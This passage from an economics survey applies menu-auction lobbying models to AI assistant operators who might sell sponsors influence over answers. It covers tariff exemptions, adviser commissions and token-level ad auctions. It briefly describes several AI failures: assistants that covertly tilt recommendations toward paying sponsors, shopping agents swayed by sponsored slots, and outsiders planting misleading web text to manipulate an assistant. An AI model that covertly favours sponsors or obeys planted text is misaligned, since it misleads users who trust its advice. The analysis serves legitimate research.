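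In about two thirds of the opposed bills, the opponents had spent no money on politics. Their objections still made a suspension much less likely, and two or more objections lowered the chance further than one did. The protection-for-sale formula can't explain this, because it predicts no protection for producers that contribute nothing, however many of them object.

Ludema and colleagues explain the result with a model in which a firm that would suffer moderately from a suspension objects without spending money, while a firm that would suffer more also lobbies. Legislators infer from whether a firm lobbies how much it would suffer. Lobbying by the firm that wanted the suspension made the suspension more likely, and lobbying by opponents made it less likely. But the number of objecting firms had a significantly larger effect than spending by either side.

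Information may not explain all of this effect. Congress passed the suspensions by unanimous consent, so one legislator acting for an opposing firm could block a bill. Ludema and colleagues estimate that the need to bargain around such vetoes accounts for about a quarter of the difference between the effect of an objection and the effect of spending by the firm that wanted the suspension. They attribute the rest to information.

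A contribution can reveal how much a firm has at stake, so it is not necessarily a purchase. Lobbying fees may pay for more than information, since a lobbyist can also reward a politician by helping with fundraising or raising the prospect of a future job. The effect of an objection that is free to make is cleaner evidence because no payment can explain it. For a similar reason, the penalty for giving to Democrats is stronger evidence of political favouritism than the reward for giving to Republicans.

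### Exemptions since 2025

The tariffs President Trump announced in April 2025 exempted a long list of goods. Reason's *These 4 Industries Successfully Lobbied Trump for Tariff Exemptions* treats the list as a guide to which industries had lobbied best. But the list leaves out industries that lobbied and failed, so we can't tell from it how much lobbying improved anyone's chances.

ProPublica looked at one of these goods, a resin whose exemption helped Reyes Holdings, a Coca-Cola bottler. The brothers who own the company have given millions of dollars to Republican causes, and the company had recently hired a lobbying firm with close ties to the White House. ProPublica could not establish whether the donations or the lobbying had influenced the decision, and people in the industry were confused about why the resin had been exempted. Some industry advocates said the administration had refused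 other requests.

Voters may also explain many of the exemptions. In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers, and he imposed new ones under a different law. American Action Forum's *Tariff Exemptions* reports that he exempted many consumer goods, including electronics and food, from both sets of tariffs to ease concern about rising prices. A government that wants to be re-elected might do this without any payment. These accounts are useful descriptions, but none compares successful and unsuccessful applicants as Fotak and colleagues did for 2018.

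### How well the evidence fits a menu auction

In a menu auction, donors make offers that depend on what the government decides. Firms that gave money in 2016 could not have been bidding for exemptions from tariffs that did not yet exist. The same timing makes it less likely that the tariffs caused the contributions. The China exemptions are therefore good evidence that the government rewarded its friends and penalised its opponents, but only indirect evidence of an auction.

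Repeated dealings could connect the two. If firms expect the government to remember who gave, and the government expects grateful firms to give again, both may behave as if they had agreed on a price. In that case, firms that won exemptions should have given more to Republicans afterwards than similar firms that were refused. Fotak and colleagues did not test this because they used only contributions from the 2016 cycle.

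The tariff suspensions are a more basic problem for the model, because firms influenced Congress without paying. A realistic version would need a government that doesn't know who will be harmed and learns this partly from firms. Influence would then depend on being heard as well as on ability to pay, and some lobbying could leave the public better off.

The China exemptions are the strongest evidence that money buys policy, and the votes in Congress are the weakest. A vote on a major bill is public, and a member's party and voters have strong views about it. An exemption for one product matters a great deal to a few firms and hardly at all to anyone else, and the trade agency could grant or refuse it with little supervision. The menu auction is most believable for narrow, loosely supervised decisions like these.

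## An AI assistant's operator as the common agent

A product recommendation from an AI assistant is a similarly narrow decision, and outsiders rarely see how it was made. If sellers can pay to change recommendations, the menu auction model may help predict which products an assistant will recommend and which sellers will pay.

The agent in this comparison is the *operator*, the company that runs the assistant, decides how it behaves and receives the revenue. The principals are *sponsors*, who pay, or offer to pay, to have the assistant favour their product or view. The argument has five premises:

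1. The operator can steer the assistant's answers.
2. Outsiders can offer the operator payments that depend on those answers.
3. The operator weighs the payments against its users' welfare.
4. Sponsors are organised, and most users are not.
5. Sponsors' bids are roughly truthful, in the menu auction's sense.

If all five are true, answers will tilt towards sponsors wherever users lose little or don't notice.

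The first premise is the easiest to accept, because operators already train and instruct their assistants. The second is currently the most doubtful. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, knew of no working system in May 2026 that openly auctioned places inside the text of answers. The third has a precedent in human advisers and search engines, which also take money from sellers and need customers to come back. The fifth matters less than it may seem, because Goldberg and Maggi derived the same tariffs from a bargaining model as from an auction.

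Little has been published on the comparison, and economists appear not to have applied common agency to an assistant's operator yet. They have studied other contracts over language models. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) reviews one in which the provider charges by the amount of text and may therefore choose its language model with its own profit in mind. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) comes closer. It studies a robot that acts for several people who want different things, though nobody pays the robot. The people first demonstrate what they prefer, and the robot then tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. They may try to mislead it, but to do so they have to choose a worse option themselves.

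LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that an AI system can perform well and be transparent yet still serve one group at the expense of others. In a menu auction, this could happen because the favoured group paid.

### Who receives the payment

Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, do not by default value money or freedom. It is therefore unclear how fines or prison could deter them, and a sponsor would have the same difficulty bribing one. The sponsor instead pays the operator, a company that does value money, to change how the language model behaves. The model is only the operator's instrument, much as a customs computer is the instrument of a government that has sold an exemption.

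An operator that tells a language model to favour a sponsor can't be sure how far the model will go. Training the model to seek money for itself would not help. Kolt warns that AI agents that valued their own resources could have dangerous conflicts of interest with the people they work for.

Some tilts don't involve a bid to the operator. Qiu and Mei distinguish paid advertising from two such cases. In the first, an operator favours its own products. That interest is part of the operator's own preferences, the d(s) of the menu auction. In the second, an outsider manipulates the assistant without the operator's help, for example by planting misleading text on a website. This manipulation is outside the auction.

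Sometimes the money goes to an intermediary other than the assistant's operator. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping agents in a marketplace that puts the products it prefers in sponsored slots near the top of the search results. With these slots, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product 63.3 percent of the time, down from 100 percent. It bought one inferior product in none of 60 attempts when the product had no sponsored slot, and in 48 when it had one. A seller would have to pay the marketplace for such a slot, so the marketplace is the common agent. The assistant's operator earns nothing from the slots and has some reason to train its model to ignore them.

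The law of agency defines the principal differently from a menu auction, in which a user who offers nothing is not a principal. At common law, Kolt explains, an agent owes the principal loyalty and may not profit from deals made on the principal's behalf. If courts applied this rule to assistants and treated the user as the principal, a sponsor's payment could be a breach of loyalty. A human agent with several principals can ask all of them to consent to a conflict of interest, but Kolt thinks this would be highly impractical, if not impossible, with millions of users.

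### What an operator could sell

An operator could sell influence at several points. During training, it could reward favorable answers about a sponsor's product, which would affect everyone who uses the model and would be slow to undo. It could add a sentence to the system instructions, the standing text that the model receives before each conversation, and delete it when the contract ends. Many assistants retrieve documents before they answer, and the operator could give a sponsor's pages a higher score in that search. It could also change how the assistant ranks products.

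The operator could make one company's service the default. Qiu and Mei give the example of an assistant choosing between Expedia and Booking.com to look for a hotel. A search engine that demotes a rival still lists it, but an assistant that consults only one of these companies doesn't retrieve the other's offers. An assistant with a memory could also store a preference for a brand, which would affect later conversations at no further cost.

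Sponsors can tie payments only to what they can observe. They can count product mentions, but a treadmill maker might also profit from answers that recommend buying a treadmill without naming a brand. Qiu and Mei know of no standard way to price this kind of framing. They suggest a retainer for a topic, and expect the buyers to be industry associations and dominant firms, which gain when the whole category sells more. They suggest measuring slow changes in users' tastes with the surveys that television advertisers use. The influence that users find hardest to detect is therefore also hard for sponsors to verify, which limits the market for it.

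A commission on sales avoids part of this problem, because the sponsor doesn't need to know how the operator produced the sale. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such simple payments. In the paper's common-agency model, the principals know the average result of the agent's efforts but not how much results vary. Whatever contracts they start with, they can do at least as well in the worst case if each pays a fixed sum plus an amount proportional to the results.

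Negotiating the payments may be harder than designing them. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes a conflict between websites that want assistants to pass on their ads, operators that earn nothing from doing so, and users who would rather not see the ads. The websites could share their advertising revenue with the operators, but every website would need an agreement with every operator. Large sponsors can afford these negotiations more easily than small ones.

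### Three products and one recommendation

In a hypothetical example, a user asks for one recommendation, and three products would suit the request. The operator maximises the payments it receives plus the welfare weight *a* times the user's benefit. If the sellers' offers are truthful, it recommends the product with the highest sum of the seller's gain and *a* times the user's benefit.

| Product | Worth to the user | Worth to its seller | Total if a = 1 | Total if a = 2.5 |
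|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 1 | 11 | 26 |
| Second | 9 | 3 | 12 | 25.5 |
| Third | 6 | 8 | 14 | 23 |

If *a* is 1, the operator recommends the third product, the worst of the three for the user. The second seller is willing to pay up to 3, and the user would get 9 from its product, so recommending it is worth up to 12 to the operator. The third product gives the user only 6, so its seller has to pay 6 to match this, and keeps 2.

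If *a* is 2.5, the operator recommends the first product, as it would if nobody could pay. The first seller still has to pay 0.5, because otherwise the second product would win with a total of 25.5 against 25. So a payment from the recommended seller doesn't prove that money changed the recommendation. But if the first seller were too small to deal with the operator, the second seller would win by paying 2.5, and the user would be 1 worse off.

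The third seller loses in this case even though it has the most to gain from a sale. *Sponsored Question Answering* (2024) derives a similar result for an auction over answers, where the advertiser with the most at stake does not always win because the platform also wants to satisfy users. For values of *a* between about 1.67 and 2, the operator recommends the second product as a compromise.

If an operator cares about its users' losses only because disappointed users leave, it has no reason to worry about losses they never discover. If users notice only two fifths of what they lose, an operator with a weight of 2.5 will act as if the weight were 1 and recommend the third product. Qiu and Mei cite an experiment in which 49 percent of users could not detect ads woven into an assistant's answers. Even a user who spots an ad can't see what the assistant would have recommended without it.

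Truthful bidding is easier here than in a contest over tariffs because each seller wants only its own product recommended, so a truthful schedule contains a single offer. The truthful equilibrium is therefore also natural in Kirchsteiger and Prat's sense, meaning that each bidder offers money for at most one action. Sellers need longer schedules when an answer compares several products and each seller cares about the order and wording.

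### How far an answer tilts

An answer can also lean towards a sponsor by degrees, for example in how warmly it describes a product. Let b be the size of the tilt. Suppose the sponsor gains πb and the user loses ½κb², where π and κ are positive numbers. A small tilt then costs the user almost nothing, but the loss rises with the square of the tilt, like the deadweight loss from a tariff. If the sponsor is the only bidder, the operator chooses b to maximise

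πb − a × ½κb².

A little more tilt brings the sponsor π and costs the user κb for each unit, so the operator stops where π = aκb. This gives

b = π/(aκ).

The tilt is large when the sponsor has much to gain, users have little to lose, or the operator cares little about them. If π = 6, κ = 2 and *a* = 2, the tilt is 1.5. The sponsor gains 9 and the user loses 2.25. The sponsor must pay the operator twice that loss, or 4.5, and keeps the other 4.5.

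Trade economists have to infer *a* from data on tariffs, but an operator may be able to choose something like it directly. *One Model, Two Markets* (2026) describes a recommendation system with a setting for how much advertisers' bids count. Turning it up is like lowering *a*, because ad revenue rises and the recommendations match users' recorded choices less well. In data from Steam, a video-game store, this trade-off was nearly constant. Where ads had been more common in the past, the system could at first raise revenue with less loss of accuracy. The setting is only a rough counterpart of *a*, because recorded choices are an imperfect measure of users' welfare.

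### Users as bidders

If users could bid too, the operator would give their losses a weight of *a* + 1, because their own offers would add to its existing concern for them. The tilt would be

b = π/((a + 1)κ).

In the example, the tilt falls from 1.5 to 1, and the users' loss falls from 2.25 to 1. Users pay 0.5, which equals the combined loss their bid causes the sponsor and the operator. They are better off than if they had offered nothing, but worse off than if nobody could pay, because then there would be no tilt.

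The operator also benefits from the users' bid. When only the sponsor bids, it pays 4.5, which just offsets the value the operator places on the harm to users. When both sides bid, the sponsor pays 3 and the users pay 0.5, for harm that the operator values at 2, so the operator gains 1.5. An operator therefore has a reason to maintain the threat of a tilt, so that users will pay to reduce the tilt.

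The most obvious bid by users is a subscription. An operator can treat users differently, so someone who pays for an ad-free service gets it whether or not anyone else pays. Users therefore don't need to organise, and Olson's free-rider problem does not arise. It does arise with a steel tariff, which is the same for every buyer, so each household can leave the lobbying to others.

In *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) study an operator that decides, question by question, whether to show a non-paying user an ad. An ad earns money immediately if the user reads the answer, but repeated ads make the user more likely to leave for good. Ad-free answers add to the good experience that eventually leads people to subscribe. The operator should show an ad only when the ad earns more than the future revenue it puts at risk. It should show fewer ads when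 users are more sensitive to them, when subscriptions are worth more and when rival assistants improve. In a simulation of 500 users over 20 periods, an operator that always showed ads earned more early on but had fewer users and subscribers later.

This explains why even an operator that cares only about profit might have a positive *a*. But the evidence is limited to theory and simulation. Zhang and colleagues also assume that exposure to ads makes people more willing to subscribe, which is less reassuring because an operator might then also gain by annoying them.

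Subscriptions protect users less against hidden bias than against visible ads. According to Qiu and Mei, in May 2026 OpenAI was testing ads for eligible users of its Free and Go plans and keeping its higher tiers ad-free. Subscribers can easily check whether they see ads, but not whether a language model's training makes it favour a brand.

A company that buys an assistant for 10,000 employees is in a stronger position because it has enough at stake to test the answers, and it can put conditions in the contract or threaten to leave. But its bid protects other users only if the change a sponsor wants would affect the company too. Business customers would object if training tilted the answers for everybody, but they have no reason to object to an instruction that the operator adds only to the free version. If operators sell influence over answers, they would probably sell it mainly where it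 doesn't affect their paying customers.

When all users get the same answers, the free-rider problem returns. Suppose a tenth of users bid against the tilt in the example. The operator then gives users' losses an average weight of 2.1 instead of 2, and the tilt falls only from 1.5 to about 1.43. The other nine tenths get the same small benefit without bidding.

Consumer groups are also unlikely to outbid a large sponsor, but they can test assistants and publish the results, which helps users notice what they are losing. In Ludema and colleagues' study of tariff suspensions, firms that spent nothing on politics still influenced Congress by objecting. Published tests could have a similar effect if users can switch to another assistant.

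### The case for paid influence

Paid influence can also be good for users. Qiu and Mei accept that people with limited time may benefit from a system that points them to relevant products. Another defence, based on the menu auction, is that the chosen answer may create the most value overall. In the three-product example with *a* at 1, the third product is worth 14 to the user and its seller together, compared with 11 for the first.

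Some of that extra value can pay for free access. Suppose an answer costs the operator 5 to produce. The third seller's payment of 6 covers the cost, and the user gets a benefit of 6 without paying. Without sponsors, the user would get the first product, worth 10, but would have to pay at least 5 for the answer, leaving a net benefit of at most 5. If the answer cost only 3 to produce, the net benefit could be 7, and the user would be better off paying. The argument for sponsorship is therefore strongest when answers are expensive to produce, or when many users could not afford a subscription.

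It also requires the operator to pass the money on to users, which competition between assistants might force it to do, and to give users' losses enough weight. In the continuous example, the total gain is highest at a tilt of 3, where the sponsor gains 18 and the user loses 9. If *a*, the weight on users' losses, is 0.5, the tilt is 6 and the sponsor's gain and the user's loss are both 36, so the tilt creates no net value. An operator with a weight of 1 would also choose a tilt of 6 if users noticed only half of their losses and it responded only to that half.

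The examples also leave out the effect on prices. Sellers that have to pay for recommendations may charge their customers more, or may end up marketing their products like a cartel, as in Bernheim and Whinston's example of shared sales agents.

### One system for many people

The formula for the tilt does not include the number of users, because doubling that number doubles both the sponsor's gain and users' combined loss, leaving the operator's choice unchanged. But the number of users does affect who finds it worthwhile to bid. Suppose the figures in the continuous example are in cents, so that the sponsor keeps 4.5 cents per answer. If a deal costs $45,000 to negotiate and monitor, it pays only when it covers more than a million answers. A popular assistant can provide that many, which no single human adviser could. Each user still loses only 2.25 cents per answer, which is too little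 to pay for a campaign.

LaCroix argues that wider deployment worsens conflicts between people's values, gaps in information and imbalances of power, and calls this a scaling hypothesis. For example, bias in an assistant's answers could become harder to notice when nearly everyone uses the same assistant, because users have less independent advice to compare them with.

Scale also makes monitoring easier. To find out whether manufacturers were paying salespeople in shops, a consumer group would have to visit many shops. But it could ask one AI assistant the same questions thousands of times and publish the results. This works less well if the answers depend on each user's history, because the testers won't see what other users see.

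Some of an assistant's many users will have opposing interests. Kolt describes a buyer and a seller who negotiate a price through AI agents run by the same company. Each side would gain if the company made that side's agent bargain harder, so the company could take bids from both without any outside sponsor. Since the two are dividing a fixed sum, the company could in theory end up with all of it.

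## Paid advice: lessons from advisers, search engines and newspapers

How far an operator tilts its answers depends on *a*, the weight it gives to users' losses. Doctors, insurance brokers, shopping sites and magazines also advise people while taking money from sellers, and economists have studied what makes them care about the people they advise.

### Commissions and suitability

In *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, Inderst and Ottaviani (2011) model an adviser who recommends one of two products, A or B, to a customer. One product suits the customer better, and the adviser has a better idea of which one than the customer does. Each product's maker promises the adviser a commission if the customer buys it. The adviser also loses an amount w if the customer buys the less suitable product. This loss might be a fine, damage to the adviser's business, or a doctor's unhappiness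 at seeing a patient do badly.

Let q be the probability, in the adviser's view, that A is the more suitable product. If the makers offer commissions of f_A and f_B, the adviser recommends A when q is at least

q* = 1/2 − (f_A − f_B)/(2w).

With equal commissions, the adviser recommends whichever product is more likely to suit the customer. If w is 20 and A's maker pays 4 more than B's, the cutoff q* falls to 0.4, so the adviser sometimes recommends A when B is more likely to suit the customer. If w is 5 and the payments are the same, q* falls to 0.1. A higher w therefore reduces the influence of payments, much as a higher *a* does.

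Only the difference between the commissions affects the advice. If both products cost the same to make, both makers pay the same commission in equilibrium, and the advice is unbiased however little the adviser cares about the customer. An adviser who cares less is easier to sway and so gets higher commissions, but the two commissions still cancel out, like the payments of the two lobbies that both pay for free trade.

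This result is less comforting than it looks, because the main version of the model assumes that the adviser always prefers selling something to selling nothing, so it can't represent advice to buy a product the customer doesn't need. Inderst and Ottaviani mention the belief that high commissions led mortgage brokers to advise people to borrow more than they could afford.

### Why disclosure and caps can backfire

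Suppose product A is cheaper to make than product B. When the two are about equally likely to suit a customer, recommending A is efficient. Commissions can lead an adviser to recommend A, because its maker earns more on each sale and can afford to pay the adviser more.

If the customer can see the commissions, a higher commission from A's maker makes a recommendation of A less convincing. The customer will then pay less for A, so its maker has to cut the price whenever it raises the commission. It can raise a hidden commission without cutting the price. Disclosure therefore lowers both commissions, but it affects the maker with lower costs more, and that maker loses market share.

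In an invented example, a doctor prescribes one of two implants, A or B, and the patient can accept it or go without. The more suitable implant is worth 80 to the patient and the other is worth 20. A costs 10 to make and B costs 22. The doctor's estimate of the probability that A is more suitable, q, is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. It is efficient for 60 percent of patients to get A.

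| Doctor's loss from a bad match (w) | Commissions | A's maker pays | B's maker pays | A's market share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Hidden | 47.3 | 46.7 | 67% |
| 2 | Disclosed | 32.2 | 31.8 | 59% |
| 20 | Hidden | 30.3 | 27.7 | 57% |
| 20 | Disclosed | 15.0 | 13.0 | 55% |

Hidden commissions give A too many patients when the doctor cares little, and disclosure brings its share close to 60 percent. When the doctor cares a lot, A already has too few patients, and disclosure leaves it with even fewer. The case for disclosure in Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* is likewise strongest where a broker's future reputation doesn't matter.

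A cap on commissions can cause a similar problem. If it is low enough that both makers pay the maximum, each implant gets half the patients, because the doctor no longer has any reason to consider costs. A total ban has the same effect. Britain banned commissions for recommending investment products from 2012.

Disclosure may also discourage advisers from becoming better informed. Customers will pay more for a product if they trust the adviser's knowledge. When commissions are hidden, competition makes sellers pass this extra money on to the adviser, who then has more reason to invest in training.

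All these results are about efficiency, and customers' welfare hardly affects them. In the model, sellers charge exactly what customers expect a recommended product to be worth, so on average customers gain nothing with or without disclosure. The model also assumes that customers correctly guess how much hidden commissions distort the advice. Someone who mistakes a chatbot's paid recommendation for impartial advice would pay too much, and the model leaves out this reason for disclosure.

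### When bias hurts the customer

An intermediary can also profit by showing people things they weren't looking for. Hagiu and Jullien (2007), in *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*, call this search diversion, which makes consumers search more than they would like. The intermediary earns more from each visit but gets fewer visits. Diversion can also influence the prices that stores set.

Suppose a shopping site earns $1.00 a visit if it takes people straight to what they want, and $1.30 if it leads them past other products first. Diversion pays unless it drives away more than 23 percent of visits. If the site also charged $1.00 a visit, it would earn $2.00 without diversion and $2.30 with it, so losing just over 13 percent of visits would make diversion unprofitable. Hagiu and Jullien's later paper, *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation, and Platform Competition*, finds that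 platforms that charge consumers for access have weaker incentives to divert them. This supports the idea that subscriptions raise the weight on users.

Charging some users and showing ads to others is more complicated. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a single chatbot operator that chooses the quality, price and amount of advertising for each plan. In the model, advertising can pay for a useful service for people who would otherwise get none, but it can make subscribers worse off, including those who never see an ad. The paper also reports that OpenAI's ads had reached an annual revenue rate of $1 billion by the end of August 2026.

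Ads on a cheaper plan let the operator charge more for the ad-free plan because they make the subscriber's alternative worse. Suppose a subscriber values the ad-free plan at $30 a month and a $10 middle plan at $25. The middle plan would leave the subscriber $15 better off, so the operator can charge at most $15 for the ad-free plan. If ads reduce the middle plan's value to $20, the operator can charge $20 for the same ad-free service. Ji and colleagues find that a moderate limit on advertising can be better for consumers as a whole than either no limit or a ban. The limit makes the cheaper plans more useful while leaving some revenue to pay for them.

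Whether bias hurts consumers also depends on how the favoured seller uses its advantage. De Cornière and Taylor (2019), in *A model of biased intermediation*, distinguish between *congruence*, where sellers gain by giving consumers a better deal, and *conflict*, where they gain at consumers' expense. For example, a free app that earns money from the time people spend on it gains by improving. If an intermediary sends it more users, each improvement earns more, so the app may invest more and consumers can end up better off than without the bias. A seller that competes mainly on price can instead use the bias to charge more, and de Cornière and Taylor find that in this case bias hurts consumers.

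Most product recommendations probably involve some of both. A hotel that an assistant favours could renovate its rooms or raise its prices, and testing only the assistant's answers would not show which it had done.

### Magazines, newspapers and pensions

Publications, like operators, need both readers and advertisers, and they usually say that advertisers don't influence what they print. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2005), in *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, tested that claim using recommendations of mutual funds, which pool the savings of many investors. Funds suit this test because researchers can observe their costs, past returns and later performance.

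They compared three personal finance magazines with two newspapers from January 1997 to December 2002. They asked whether a publication was more likely to recommend a company's funds if the company had advertised there in the previous twelve months. They controlled for each fund's size, fees, past returns and independent rating, and for the company's total advertising. This last control matters because even Consumer Reports, which accepts no advertising, tended to recommend funds from companies that advertised a lot.

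| Publication | Share of ad revenue from mutual funds | Did advertisers get more favourable mentions? |
|---|---|---|
| Kiplinger's Personal Finance | 28% | Yes |
| SmartMoney | 16% | Yes |
| Money | 15% | Yes |
| Wall Street Journal | 3.8% | No clear link |
| New York Times | 1.1% | No clear link |

In Money, $1 million of advertising by a fund company raised the chance of a positive mention for each of its funds by 0.2 percentage points, compared with a typical chance of 0.5 percent. The same spending roughly doubled the chance in SmartMoney and more than doubled it in Kiplinger's. In the year after a positive mention, a fund received new investment worth 7 to 15 percent of its assets.

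The pattern fits the idea that a publication favors advertisers more when it depends on them. But five publications are too few to establish this, and the newspaper columns also differed in kind. The Wall Street Journal's column, for example, rarely recommended a course of action.

The bias seems to have cost readers little. Reuter and Zitzewitz predicted which funds the magazines would have chosen without it, and these did about as well as the funds the magazines actually chose. One reason may be that the magazines had many similar funds to choose from, so favouring an advertiser did little harm, as with a small tilt in an assistant's answers. Another possible explanation is that the recommendations were not much use anyway. They did little to predict returns, and the magazines would have done significantly better by listing the cheapest funds of each type.

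A magazine can favour its advertisers without anyone writing a false review. Reuter and Zitzewitz describe an earlier study by Reuter of Wine Spectator, which says it rates wines in blind tastings. Advertisers' wines got slightly higher ratings than one would expect from their ratings in a rival magazine without advertising. About half the difference was associated with Wine Spectator's selective retasting of advertisers' wines.

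More is at stake when advertisers want a publication to leave something out. Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021) examined how American newspapers covered car safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. Recalls are a good test because readers want to know about the danger, while carmakers want less coverage. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. People can compare a recommended fund with others, but they can't easily notice that a newspaper has left out an article or that an assistant has left out a warning.

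Evidence on commissions in financial advice is less clear. Alcalde and Vial (2020), in *Intermediary Commissions in a Regulated Market with Heterogeneous Customers*, studied a retirement market in which commissions were transparent and customers paid them. Two successive reforms narrowed the gap between the commissions on different products. If advisers had been steering customers towards the product with the higher commission, we would expect demand to shift away from it. Some of the changes in demand were consistent with biased advice, but others were harder to explain. The effects of changing commissions may therefore be hard for a regulator to predict, even when the commissions are transparent.

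### Repeat custom and the ability to check

An adviser who expects to stay in business for a long time has more to lose from bad advice. In one version of Inderst and Ottaviani's model, a single unsuitable sale puts the adviser out of business, so w equals the value of all future commissions. High commissions then partly protect the customer, because they give the adviser more to lose. By the same reasoning, an operator with a profitable advertising business has a reason not to ruin it with bad recommendations.

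This works only if customers find out that the advice was bad. They can usually tell once they have stayed at a hotel, but may not find out for decades that they chose the wrong pension. Reputation can also be shared. Reuter and Zitzewitz point out that a magazine that favours advertisers may damage trust in other magazines too, and it has little reason to consider that harm.

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, study how quickly experience can expose exaggeration. In their model, a user's own AI agent collects recommendations from several platforms, each of which can overstate its product's quality. If nobody checks past claims, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims the maximum quality. The descriptions are then useless, so the user in effect chooses at random.

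The user's agent can do better by tracking how far each platform's past claims exceeded the truth and discounting its next claim accordingly. But it learns only about products the user has tried. Suppose values range from 0 to 1 and each platform always exaggerates by the same amount. In the simplest version, the average loss per purchase from exaggeration is at most the number of platforms divided by the number of purchases. With 10 platforms and 100 purchases, this is 0.1.

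More choice can make the user worse off early on. Suppose the user's original platform offers products worth 0.5, and nine others become available, one with products worth 1 and eight with products worth nothing. If all ten claim a value of 1, the user's first five purchases are worth at most 0.3 on average, less than the 0.5 from staying on the original platform. In tests based on Amazon data, checking past claims helped, but users still did worse on average than if they had stayed on their original platform.

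Asking for a neutral comparison table may be a quicker way to check for bias. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that this cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source language models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. This is encouraging for users who suspect bias, but it doesn't protect those who don't ask for a table, and an operator that sold influence could train its model to bias the table too.

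### Does competition between assistants help?

Users could also compare the answers of rival assistants. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that this can work even if every assistant is biased. Their example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies.

Suppose drug X is worth 10 to a patient and drug Y is worth 8. An assistant sponsored by X's maker adds 4 to the value of X, so it acts as if the drugs were worth 14 and 8. One sponsored by Y's maker acts as if they were worth 10 and 12. The averages are 12 and 10, so the biases cancel and X keeps its true lead of 2. More generally, Collina and colleagues assume that some weighted combination of the assistants' goals is close to the user's own. Under this and some assumptions about what the user can learn, the user does about as well in equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned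 assistant.

The user doesn't need to calculate the average. Each assistant has an incentive to reveal facts that favour its sponsor's drug, and together they can fully inform the doctor. In another version, the user tests all the assistants and picks the best one, so they must compete on usefulness. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the result to many users with different goals, if assistants can adapt to each user and a similar condition holds.

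The biases don't cancel if they all point the same way. If an industry association pays for every assistant to favour drugs over exercise, no combination of the assistants' goals will match the patient's. The same problem arises if one large advertiser sponsors all the leading assistants. Collina and colleagues also assume that users know how each assistant behaves or can measure how well it serves them, which is hard when the bias is subtle.

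Competition may raise or lower *a*, the weight an operator gives its users. Suppose a user who notices a loss of $1 has a 5 percent chance of leaving, and the operator expects to earn another $20 from that user. The loss then costs the operator $1 on average, so *a* is 1. A new rival might double the chance of leaving to 10 percent, but it might also reduce the future earnings from each user. If they fall to $10, *a* is still 1, and if they fall to $5, *a* is 0.5. Inderst and Ottaviani similarly argue that advisers may care less about whether a product suits the customer when they expect competition to intensify. They mention Britain's pension market, where commissions rose sharply after liberalisation in the late 1980s and allegations of misselling followed.

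Operators may also compete for advertising revenue in ways that hurt users. The Institute for New Economic Thinking makes this argument about privacy, citing an estimate by the British competition authority that firms earn around 70 percent less if they don't use personal data to target ads. An operator that turned down sponsors could likewise have less money to improve its assistant. If users can easily tell which assistant is more capable but not which is biased, they may leave the honest operator for its rival.

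Users who dislike ads have alternatives. Some of the major AI products that Qiu and Mei compared in May 2026 carried advertising, while the operators of others had explicitly committed to remaining ad-free. How readily people switch is uncertain. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* analyses app-store data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025 and finds little evidence that they took users from one another. Major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole market. This suggests that operators faced only a weak threat of losing users in those years, though the threat could grow once there are fewer new users to attract.

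Economists do not yet seem to have a model of several ad-funded chatbots competing for the same users. Ji and colleagues model only one operator, and the competing platforms in Zheng and colleagues' model don't sell advertising. The existing work suggests that competition will make operators give more weight to losses that users can notice and blame on a particular assistant, as long as keeping those users remains profitable. For losses that users never notice, competition may only reduce profits and make sponsors' money harder to refuse.

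## Auctions for influence over a model's answers

An operator that took sponsors' money would still need a way to turn bids into text. A prose answer lacks the numbered places that a search engine can sell above its results, and a sponsored phrase in one sentence affects what makes sense in the next. Since 2023, researchers have designed several auctions for this problem. Most rely on how a language model writes, drawing each word at random from a list of possible words with different probabilities. A sponsor can pay to make the wording it wants more likely.

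### Bidding on words and sentences

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposes an auction for every *token*, the word or piece of a word that a language model adds at each step. Each advertiser submits one bid and its own language model, which writes the kind of ad the advertiser wants. In the simplest version, the auction averages the models' probabilities for the next token, weighted by the bids, and draws the token from the result. Suppose an airline bids 3 and a hotel bids 1. If the airline's model gives the word "fly" a probability of 80 percent and the hotel's gives it 20 percent, the auction gives it 65 percent. In a demonstration with two advertisers, changing the bids moved the text smoothly from one company's ad, through a joint ad, to the other's.

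As in a second-price auction, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. The auction fills a space that the operator has set aside for advertising, so nothing in the auction represents the user's interest.

Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) object in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* that an advertiser could pay for most of a sentence and then lose the auction for the token that would have named its brand. An advertiser could also gain by submitting a model that misrepresents what it wants. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this misrepresentation in *Token-Level Advertising*. In their auction, advertisers report how much each possible next token would be worth to them, given how the answer might continue, and the payments make truthful reporting their best strategy at every step. These reports are hard to work out, so the operator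 trains a model to produce them for the advertisers, who then have to trust the operator to represent them accurately.

Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues (2024), in *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation*, auction larger segments, such as sentences. Just as an assistant may retrieve documents before it answers, their system retrieves ads. Each advertiser bids an amount per click, and its chance of winning a segment is

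(its bid × its ad's relevance) / (the sum of bid × relevance over all advertisers).

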